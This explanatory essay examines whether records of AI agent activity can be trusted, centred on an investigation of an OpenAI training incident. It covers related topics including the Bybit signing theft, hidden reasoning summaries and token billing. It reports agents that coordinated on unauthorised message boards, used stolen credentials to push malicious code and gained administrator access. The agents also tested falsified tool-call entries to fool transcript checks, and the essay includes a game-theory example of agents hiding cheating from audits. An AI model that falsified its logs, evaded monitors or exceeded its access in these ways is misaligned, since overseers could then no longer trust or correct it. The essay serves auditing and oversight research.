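To test the larger collection, the investigators again drew 100 random messages that agents had sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. For each message, an AI analyst searched the transcripts for the exact action that posted it. The board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so a message on the board with no matching action in any transcript means that part of the transcripts is missing.

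The analyst found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages. According to the report, it found the likely author of another six without finding the action, and couldn't identify the author of the last one. In three cases the transcript ended before the agent posted the message, and in two the action fell in a stretch lost when the agent's working environment restarted. (The published breakdown of the untraced messages adds up to eight rather than seven, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

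Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the board's activity, because many ended early or had gaps. A separate calculation suggested that restarts alone had removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

A sample of 100 leaves a fairly wide margin of error. A count of 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. For the agents themselves, a count of 99 is compatible with a share as low as about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over 95%".

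The estimate also covers only activity that left a message on that board. An agent that took part in the attack but never posted could not appear in the sample, and the rule used to select transcripts would have missed any agent that never mentioned the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, including through an outside service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the shared software store. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that the other routes carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

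The order of events was also uncertain, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are good enough to establish the general course of the attack, but are weaker evidence about which of two agents did something first.

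### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request to run a command or use other software, and in these cases the transcript didn't match what happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

Every case the investigators found was a small test of this kind and easy to recognise. They found no agent that had used the method to disguise a large part of its work. They also saw many attempts to erase earlier entries but no successful ones.

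The true number of falsified transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the AI program that counted them missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. More importantly, a successful falsification might leave nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they would expect to see attempts between crude tests and a perfect disguise, and they found none. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that they saw nearly all the relevant activity and that their AI analysts recognised it.

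The agents' reasoning was some help. The investigators searched for attempts to manipulate it and found none, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. They could therefore still learn from an agent's reasoning that it was testing a falsification, even if its commands looked innocent. Investigators can't count on this in future cases.

A hash chain would not have exposed these entries. They were already false when the software wrote them, so the chain would have preserved the false version and a witness would have vouched for it. Preventing this requires a recorder that the agent can't influence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, used one that recorded every action from outside the environment where the agents worked.

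### What rested on OpenAI's word

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide. Several parts of their account therefore depend on the company's statements:

- OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction.
- OpenAI stated that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the software store, and that no critical steps were missing from the days before. The investigators saw only one transcript from that period.
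- OpenAI stated that the main model in the attack was a research model not intended for release. This model accounted for about 95% of the agents. The investigators could not run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

If an outside party had stored a count and a hash of the transcripts each day in July, the investigators could have checked whether the files they received in August were the same ones. By the time they arrived, it was too late to create that evidence.

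The copy of the message board, which OpenAI made on 20 July, has a similar weakness. By 19 July, OpenAI says, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days. In the transcripts they did have, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages but never succeeded, and they seemed to have little reason to do so. Wijk and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

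Kuan told Help Net Security that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of its logs. Kuan also said the company had counted roughly 17,600 actions over five days and found it impractical to reconstruct them by hand. At one action per minute, one person would need more than 12 days without a break to read through all the actions.

### AI analysts and their errors

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three read many messages and selected passages themselves, but say they often had to defer to the AI analysts.

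Some of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

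GPT-5.6 Sol also had something of a conflict of interest in its analysis, because it was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators never caught it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. The same doubt applies to the completeness estimate, because an AI analyst did the tracing. A person could check the 93 matches far more easily than find them, so that result is probably more reliable than broad judgements about what the agents were trying to do.

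Wijk and colleagues believe that a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that an investigation on this scale would have been impossible without AI. An easier improvement would have been to use another company's model as the analyst, which would have had its own faults but would not have been judging copies of itself.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who used AI agents to look for faults in AI systems wanted to know how reliable the agent that detected failures was, and why another agent chose the tests it did. The study recommends that auditors record which versions of the agents and prompts they use, and evaluate them regularly. In an investigation like this one, the evaluation could include planting known falsifications in a few transcripts and counting how many the analysts find.

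### Objections to the terms

Critics argued that the team was too small and its task too narrow. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. However, by its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of its systems after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded why the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that agents had been coordinating before the runs they could study.

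Critics also objected to OpenAI's control over the text. The company could remove any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. Future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Some critics said that nobody should call such a report independent, and the law should require companies to admit outside investigators after a serious incident.

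The investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, and they state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied much more data than it had first planned. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future influenced some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, but they stand by their findings.

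The critics are right that the report can't establish how serious the whole episode was, because its terms excluded most of the relevant questions. The terms are less of a problem for the narrower findings, because OpenAI let the investigators publish that its transcripts contained falsified entries, even though it had little to gain from this. Outsiders still can't check that finding because they don't have the transcripts. They have to trust the investigators, who relied partly on what OpenAI told them.

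### When checks encourage concealment

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected someone to check them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the incident mathematically and concludes that, in general, a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. Telling the agents that nobody will check would weaken that incentive, but they might then cheat on the test, and the evaluators wouldn't know whether they had.

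More frequent audits deter some violations but can make the remaining ones better concealed, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose agent A gains 4 points by cheating and agent B gains 10. Either agent loses 20 points if caught. An audit detects open cheating 90% of the time. An agent can hide its cheating with effort worth 3 points, and an audit then detects it only 20% of the time. The table gives the average result of each choice.

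| Choice | A, 10% of runs audited | B, 10% audited | A, 50% audited | B, 50% audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 2.2 | 8.2 | −5 | 1 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.6 | 6.6 | −1 | 5 |
| Don't cheat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the auditor checks 10% of runs, both agents do best by cheating openly, and the auditor catches each of them 9% of the time. When the auditor checks half the runs, A stops cheating, but B starts hiding its cheating. The auditor catches B only 10% of the time, despite doing five times as many audits. An auditor who counted only open violations would wrongly conclude that cheating had stopped.

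More frequent audits did get A to stop cheating, but better audits would do more about B. If each audit detected hidden cheating 80% of the time, hiding it would no longer be worth the effort. B would go back to cheating openly, and the auditor would catch it 45% of the time.

The example assumes that agents know how often audits happen, weigh the consequences accurately and can conceal what they did using a fixed amount of resources. Real agents may not behave like this. The agents at OpenAI were wrong about whether anyone would check their transcripts at all.

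Experiments have had mixed results on how AI agents respond to the prospect of a check. In the registered tests in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, which used 20 small programming tasks, a warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models from cheating, whereas one sentence stating the rule stopped all of them. The ExploitGym agents' instructions also clearly told them to use only the specified flaw, but many spent days trying to get around this rule. Many of them also had a task that they couldn't complete honestly, which may explain part of the difference.

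Auditors have limited time as well. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to find violations by a firm. If people have to review every case the AI flags, a partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring the firm. False alarms then matter as much as the number of violations detected. The three investigators at OpenAI also ran out of time to read the results of several of their own searches.

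Defenders can also plant bait. *It's time for some game theory*, a newsletter post by Gans (2026) cited in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, recommends honeytokens, false pieces of data that alert defenders when an intruder uses them. Agents that suspect such traps might act more cautiously even where there are none. The mathematical model supports this, but it treats the agents' fear of detection as fixed and known, so it offers little insight into agents that share information about which data are bait, as hundreds of agents on a message board could do.

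### What the law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

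The Act's logging articles do not require hash chains, witnesses or any other tamper evidence. A newsletter issue, *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?*, argues that the Act in effect requires organisations to prove what an AI system did, not just assert it, but a company could reasonably read the same articles as requiring an ordinary log. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter them, but this wouldn't stop a provider from editing its own records.

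Customers and insurers may be the first to press for stronger records. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logs, and that insurers have begun to ask about them. The newsletter reports that Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, goes further in its guidance and does not accept logs that a lender can modify.

Even after the new dates, the Act's logging duties would probably not cover a case like the one at OpenAI. They apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market.

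## Whether the screen shows what was signed

A reviewer can have a complete, unaltered record and still misjudge it, because nobody reads a record directly. A digital signature covers bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store text. For example, a computer stores "not" as 110, 111 and 116. A program turns these numbers into letters, headings and tables, and the reviewer judges what the program displays.

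Cryptographers call the ideal "what you see is what you sign", a phrase that Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined in a 1998 paper on legally binding signatures. A system meets it if a signed document has one fixed meaning and contains nothing hidden that could appear later. An ordinary word-processor file may not, for example if a contract has a field that shows today's date as the payment deadline. The deadline then changes every day, even though the bytes stay the same and the signature stays valid.

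Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one possible representation of them.

### From genuine bytes to a mistaken judgement

The argument runs as follows:

1. The signature is genuine, so the bytes that arrived are the ones that somebody signed.
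2. The reviewer judges what a display program made from those bytes.
3. Checking the signature does not check the display program.
4. The reviewer may therefore confirm a valid signature and then judge something that nobody signed.

The third step is the most open to question. A reviewer could check the display program too, for instance by comparing its hash with the one its publisher lists. But the browser and the operating system also affect what appears, and the reviewer would read the result of the check on the same screen.

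The argument shows only that a mismatch is possible. Display programs nearly always show files correctly, and their mistakes don't change the bytes, so a suspicious auditor can open the file in another program. But someone approving a payment may discover the mistake too late to correct it. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a faulty signing platform can also put liability on the wrong party. A court might hold a person to terms they never saw, or excuse someone who falsely blames the computer for terms they did accept.

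### The Bybit theft

Attackers exploited this gap in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The case did not involve AI output, but it shows in unusual detail how people can approve one thing while looking at another.

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve of the digital currency ether in a wallet that required three people's approval for any payment. The signers used Safe, a web application that displays a proposed transaction and collects the signatures. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed with a Ledger, a small device that holds a secret key and has its own screen.

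Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says Zhou was at home in Singapore on 21 February 2025 when he and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer. Half an hour later, the company's finance chief called to tell him that all the ether was gone. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible.

The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer. They then planted malicious code on Safe's website, where it stayed from 19 to 21 February, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that this code did not change other customers' transactions. When Bybit's signers approved a transfer from the reserve, the code sent them a different transaction to sign.

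| | What the signers expected | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Operation type | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a *delegate call*, which runs another program's code with the wallet's own authority |
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A program that the attackers had written |
| Effect | A transfer of ether | The attackers gained control of the wallet |

Two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, investigated the theft for Bybit. Bybit announced that neither had found any sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Bybit had an interest in saying so, but Safe also confirmed that attackers had compromised its systems. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that files saved by the Chrome browser still contained the malicious code, although someone had removed it from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft.

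On the day of the theft, the security company Trail of Bits wrongly suggested in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers controlled the signers' own computers. It was a reasonable guess because thieves had taken about $50 million from another company, Radiant Capital, that way four months earlier, as CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* recounts.

It is less certain exactly what all three signers saw. Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the theft that Safe's page had shown the correct details at the genuine web address. That fits the forensic evidence. He also said he hadn't checked the transaction on his Ledger, and he had little reason to invent this. Rivas and colleagues had to infer what the page showed the other signers.

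### Would an independent display have stopped it?

Zhou already had an independent display, because the code on Safe's website couldn't control the Ledger's screen. But that screen was hard to read. Protos' *Ledger faces backlash for charging fees on ‘free’ security upgrade* reports that Ledger devices showed raw transaction data at the time.

Rivas and colleagues show the expected and altered requests side by side in a common wallet program. Both are mostly long strings of digits and letters. An alert signer might have noticed that the operation type was 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had also used type 1 for a genuine transfer on 14 January. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes such details as nearly impossible for most users to detect.

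CertiK's criticism of the signer for not checking the Ledger is fair but incomplete. A screen with the words "Give control of this wallet to a new program" would probably have stopped the theft. Raw data might have helped only if the device displayed the destination and a signer compared it with a written list of Bybit's addresses. Requiring three signatures added less protection than it seemed to, because all three signers relied on the same web page.

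Rivas and colleagues also suggest two measures that don't depend on anyone reading a screen. Bybit could have used simpler wallet software that allowed only ordinary transfers, not delegate calls. It could also have used a program to check each transaction against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations. That program would have needed to hold one of the required keys or run before anyone signed, because the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves.

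### How AI output can look different on screen

A screen can show AI output incorrectly even when no attacker is involved. Many chat programs treat asterisks and underscores as formatting marks. If a model writes the formula `price*rate*days`, the screen may show "priceratedays" with "rate" in italics. The Python function name `__init__` may appear as "init" in bold. A developer who copies either from the screen gets broken code, even though the model wrote it correctly and the provider's signature is valid.

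Programs also hide text to save space. Some code-review sites collapse very large files until the reviewer clicks on them, and many agent tools show only the first lines of a long result. If a review of login code lists nine minor problems and then a serious one, a developer who sees only the first eight may reasonably think the code is nearly ready.

Individual characters can also mislead reviewers. Some have no width, so they are invisible on screen, and others look identical to each other. A reviewer could therefore read two variable names as the same when the program treats them as different.

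The closest parallel to Bybit is an agent's request for permission to act. A developer sees a command in a small box and clicks "Allow", which approves the whole command that the harness holds, including any part that didn't fit in the box. A safer harness would show the whole command, mark unusual characters, and keep the button inactive until the developer had scrolled to the end. But this would also slow down every harmless request, and people who have to scroll through fifty a day will probably stop reading.

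### The remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a secure attention key, a key combination like Windows NT's Ctrl-Alt-Del that only the operating system can respond to. Pressing it takes almost no effort, but it guarantees only that the user has reached the system's own prompt. It doesn't guarantee anything about a page drawn by an ordinary program, so it would not have helped Bybit's signers, who were using the genuine Safe website.

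A separate device can show the essential content on a screen that the computer does not control. *SoK* (2024), a review of cryptocurrency wallets, notes that users can't verify the details of what a device signs unless the device has its own screen. Payments suit this approach well. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) describes an EU rule under which a payment's authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and stops working if either changes.

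More complicated transactions need to be translated into readable terms. In an example from Trail of Bits, a currency exchange appears as a list of entries such as "amountIn: 500000000000000000". With the right instructions, a device can instead show "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" and a time limit. In 2025 fewer than 200 applications had their own software for Ledger devices, partly because such software is expensive to write and maintain.

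A shared format for such instructions, ERC-7730, makes this much less work, since a developer only has to write a short file. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced a public registry of these files, which the Ethereum Foundation looks after. Anyone can contribute a file, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet maker chooses which reviewers to trust.

Trail of Bits claims that if an attacker compromises a computer and tampers with a transaction, the description on the device will change. That is true if the description file is accurate. Because the file is separate from the transaction, an inaccurate file could describe a harmful transaction as harmless. The people who review the file are therefore as important as the device, although checking one file in advance is much easier than decoding every transaction under time pressure.

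For text, the corresponding remedy is a plain view that shows each character as stored, marks the invisible ones and collapses nothing. It would show `price*rate*days` correctly. But it would make tables and mathematical formulas harder to read, and it would mark a lot of harmless text because some languages need invisible characters for correct spelling.

A canonical view keeps the formatting but fixes its rules, so every program produces the same page from the same bytes. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* takes a related approach to documents in XML, a structured text format. It uses signed stylesheets, which contain the instructions for turning data into a page. A viewer that handled every kind of file this way would be a very large program, so it would be hard to check.

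The last remedy is to use two displays built by different parties. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other, though this gives little protection if the same attacker can reach both. It also takes time. The full procedure that Trail of Bits describes has three steps:

1. The user reads the transaction on the main computer.
2. The user compares its hash with the one on the signing device.
3. The user decodes it again on a second computer.

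This takes several minutes per transaction, and Trail of Bits believes that few people, if any, do it routinely. Someone who approves 20 transactions a day at three minutes each would spend an hour on it.

### How reliably people notice a problem

People are not very good at comparing codes. Tan, Bauer and colleagues tested this with 661 participants in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017). The participants compared fingerprints, which are short codes computed from cryptographic keys, and faced a simulated attack in which the two codes were similar but not identical. The attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best design and 72% with the worst. A system that asks people to compare codes should therefore use a design that has done well in tests, or let a machine compare them.

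People often misjudge what a request means even when the screen is accurate. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed six simulated requests to people who had used cryptocurrency wallets. One group saw a copy of a standard wallet screen, and the other saw the same screen with a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk warning. The table gives the share of each group that approved each request.

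| Request | Risk | Standard screen | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Respond to a phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

On the standard screen, about a third of the participants approved the dangerous requests and about 40% refused the harmless ones. The explanations reduced both kinds of error. In an earlier survey of 50 users, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at technical details like the expiry time. A signer with these habits would probably have missed the changed operation type at Bybit.

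Qin and Duan report 128 participants, 64 in each group, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and one of their statistical tests also gives a total of 103. With groups that small, the improvement on the phishing request could be due to chance, but the improvement on the unlimited spending request almost certainly isn't. The participants had no money at stake. The explanation and the coloured warning appeared together, so it isn't clear how much each helped.

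More importantly for a case like Bybit, the explanations were always true, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a false one. One participant worried that a wrong explanation "would be worse than no explanation". That seems plausible, since someone who has learned to rely on a green label has less reason to read the rest.

### From a payment to 5,000 lines of code

A separate display works for a payment because the amount and the recipient are nearly all that matters. They fit on a tiny screen, and the person paying knows in advance what both should be. Suppose an agent has written a 5,000-line change to the website, including the login code. A device that shows five lines at a time would need 1,000 screens. A developer who reads 400 lines an hour would need more than 12 hours to read the change once, and as long again to read it on a second display. The developer also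 wouldn't know in advance what each line should be, so there would be nothing to check the display against.

The device could show a hash of the change, which would assure the developer that the change about to go live is the one colleagues reviewed earlier. This helps protect against a late substitution, but it doesn't show that those colleagues had an accurate display or understood what they read.

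The device could instead list the change's main effects, such as the files it touches, the outside software it adds and the permissions it alters. A program can work these out from the code by fixed rules, and the list might fit on one screen. But a small edit can matter more than all the rest. If the change removes the word "not" from the password check, the list might contain only "login file: 1 line changed". Bybit's signers had a similar problem, because the crucial difference included a single digit.

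A developer could also spot-check the main screen by having a second device display 100 of the 5,000 lines, chosen at random. If the main screen shows 250 lines incorrectly, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is over 99%. If it shows only one line incorrectly, the chance is 2%. Spot checks would therefore catch a display bug that affects many lines but would usually miss a targeted alteration. The malicious code on Safe's website was targeted in this way, so other customers who tested the page would have found nothing wrong.

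None of these fully replaces the two lines on a payment device. The best substitute is probably to make each decision smaller. A team could limit agents to changes of at most 200 lines and send any change that touches the login code to a separate, slower review. *Intent-Bound Authorization* similarly requires a separate approval process for the kind of operation used against Bybit. A second computer, with different display software, could fetch the login change by its hash and show every character of it. At 400 lines an hour, reading 200 lines there would take half an hour, which is reasonable for the code that keeps intruders out. The team would still have to read the other 4,800 lines on an ordinary screen or accept a summary of them.

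## When the reviewer is given a summary instead

A team that can't read thousands of lines of code may read a summary instead. Even if the provider's system wrote the summary, nobody altered it on the way, and the screen shows every word, it is still a different text from the code under review. Reviewers can't use a hash or signature to check whether it represents the code fairly.

Suppose a model reasons for two pages about the change to the login code and writes near the end, "I haven't tested an empty password, but a comment says the security team approved this, so I'll approve it too." A second model condenses the two pages to "Reviewed the login check and found it ready to merge." The developer receives that sentence unaltered and reasonably assumes the first model tested the login check.

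There is a similar gap when an agent reports on its own work, or when an AI reviewer reads a long record so people don't have to.

### What providers show of a model's reasoning

The large commercial providers do not return raw reasoning through their APIs. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* (November 2026 version) describes the same default for newer Claude models and adds that no display setting returns the raw text. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record with every step of reasoning, and a summary that may be empty.

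Open models are different because whoever runs one can read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains where the company's open gpt-oss models put their raw reasoning, and adds that its hosted models will not offer it "for the time being". The table's entries for OpenAI and Google reflect documentation from mid-2026.

| Models | Raw reasoning | Summary |
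|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Withheld | Only on request |
| Anthropic's newer Claude models | Withheld | Only on request |
| Google's Gemini models | Withheld | Optional, and sometimes empty |
| OpenAI's open gpt-oss models | Available to whoever runs the model | Up to whoever runs the model |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* advised customers who needed the full text to contact the sales team. By default, Opus models up to 4.6 still return a summary, while those from 4.7 onwards return an empty field. On several newer models, asking for the reasoning in the answer can lead to a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction".

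A model may have reasoned even when the reviewer receives no summary. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that they weren't getting the summaries they had requested. OpenAI replied that it expected this for some requests, particularly those that let the model use tools. Claude's API gives a clearer signal. An empty block means that the model wrote something Anthropic withheld, usually reasoning, while a request simple enough to need no reasoning produces no block.

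### Reasons for withholding it, and objections

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries, and Anthropic's documentation gives "preventing misuse". Neither reason specifies the danger. It may be that raw reasoning contains details the model would leave out of its answer, such as the steps of an attack.

Another reason to show only a summary is to prevent copying, since a competitor could train its own model on the full reasoning. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a developer on Google's forum guessed that Google wanted either to make it harder for competitors to learn from Gemini or to hide parts of its training data. They argued that the change did neither and only harmed developers. The guess about competitors is plausible but unconfirmed.

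Google said publicly that it switched to summaries for readability. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, calls the change "purely cosmetic". He says that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app and that hiding it makes the app cleaner.

Raw reasoning is hard to read. *ReTrace* (2025) tested a tool that draws interactive diagrams of a model's reasoning. When participants estimated how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its own work, their median error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with the diagrams. They also found the raw text repetitive and struggled to tell where one phase of the reasoning ended and the next began.

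This is a good reason to offer a summary, but not to remove the original. An app could show the summary first and put the full text behind a button. Few users would press it, but developers tracing a fault would, and so would auditors.

In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in the session logs on his own computer. He found a signature about 600 characters long and no text. His title goes a little too far, because the displayed text is an authentic summary, but he is right that a log like this doesn't contain the model's reasoning. A company that stores such logs for a future investigation may not discover that the reasoning is missing until it needs them.

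### How summaries compare with the original

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. It also says that a different model writes them, and that the model doing the reasoning is never shown the summaries. The model that reviewed the login code therefore can't correct a bad summary of its reasons. If the summary contains a mistake, a reader can't tell which of the two models made it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares displayed summaries with the hidden reasoning behind them. On programming contest problems, Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. A summary is supposed to be shorter, but it becomes a problem if it omits something that would change the reader's mind.

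The researchers examined the content of 18 pieces of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on problems from a 2025 American mathematics contest. They kept only texts whose length was within 5% of the length the provider reported. AI tools suggested cases to look at, and the researchers read every pair themselves. They found oddities consistent with a weaker model summarising a stronger model's work.

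In 9 of the 18 Opus cases, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before the derivation. The model may have remembered the answer, since the contest took place in 2025, or made a quick guess and then checked it. If a summary gave only the derivation, an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can solve new problems could mistake a remembered answer for one the model had worked out.

The comparison covers 33 texts from one contest, with one attempt per problem, so it can't show how often a summary of a code review would mislead. The full text might not settle the matter either, because *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that visible reasoning isn't necessarily faithful.

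### Encrypted copies of the reasoning

Although developers can't read the raw reasoning, the provider often sends it to them in encrypted form. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, but the provider doesn't always store the conversation between requests. Some customers forbid it to. The developer's software therefore carries the reasoning back and forth:

1. The model reasons, then asks to use a tool or gives an answer.
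2. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a key that it keeps, and sends the encrypted block along with the visible text.
3. The developer's software stores the block and returns it unchanged with the next request.
4. The provider decrypts the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and gives the reasoning back to the model.

Anthropic calls the encrypted text a "signature". Google's *Thought signatures* uses a similar name and tells developers they must return these blocks in later requests. Google rejects a request that lacks a required block, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

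The name is misleading. Anyone can check a digital signature with the signer's public key, but the cryptographer Matthew Green found no such signature in Anthropic's blocks when he tested them for *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, in which one secret key both hides the text and protects it against changes, so only someone who holds that key can check them.

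A toy version shows the difference. Letters again run from a = 1 to z = 26. To encrypt "not", the provider moves each letter forward by a secret number, 5, which gives "sty". The provider also adds the original letter values (14 + 15 + 20 = 49), multiplies the sum by a second secret number, 7, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives a check code of 13. The developer receives "sty" and 13.

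If someone changes "sty" to "stz", the provider decrypts it to "nou". The letters now add up to 50, which gives a check code of 20, so the provider rejects the block. The developer can't decrypt or check the block without the two secret numbers. As far as the developer can tell, "sty" might stand for "not", any other three-letter word, or nothing.

In May 2026, Green found that the providers rejected every altered block but accepted genuine blocks that he had moved to a different conversation, or even to a different customer's account. He concluded that each provider probably used a single key for everyone. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications.

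On seven newer models, the API also checks the conversation that came before the block, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. If the developer's software has since changed the standing instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message, the API may reject the request. Blocks from four of these models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one.

Anthropic can use these checks to be fairly sure that a block holds Claude's own reasoning and belongs to the conversation in which it appears, but the developer gets no such assurance. Someone who wants to show an auditor why the model approved the login change may have an encrypted copy of the right text but no way to open it. Even if the provider decrypted it, the auditor would have to trust the provider's account of what it contained. The provider could prove its account by handing over the key, but it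 can't reasonably do that if the same key protects every customer's reasoning.

### Paying for hidden reasoning

Customers also pay for reasoning they can't see. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens (86%) are hidden reasoning. Both OpenAI and Anthropic charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary, so a customer can't check the bill by counting the visible text.

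*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could take advantage of this. The simplest way would be to report more tokens than the model wrote. A more careful provider could add real but useless tokens, so that the reported count would still be accurate.

*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party audit the count without seeing the reasoning itself. For each hidden token, the provider supplies an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. The audit has two parts:

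- To check the quantity, the provider commits to the full set of embeddings. The auditor compares the number of entries with the bill and confirms that the embeddings it examines belong to the committed set.
- To check the content, the auditor measures how closely the hidden tokens relate to the answer. Random filler should stand out as irrelevant.

Suppose the model wrote 1,000 tokens about the login code and the provider bills for 3,000. The provider needs 2,000 extra entries that look relevant to the answer. It can copy the model's own reasoning, which is about the login code and so should pass the second test.

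In *Token Inflation* (2026), a simulated dishonest provider reused reasoning or invented plausible passages to inflate its token counts by an average of 1,469% without detection. At that rate, a customer whose model wrote 1,000 tokens would pay for 15,690.

Publishing the reasoning would not give a reader the exact token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Token Inflation* also tested an auditor that looks for suspicious patterns across many reported counts. The provider still overcharged by about 51% overall by over-reporting on some requests and under-reporting on others, even though the auditor could see the full text.

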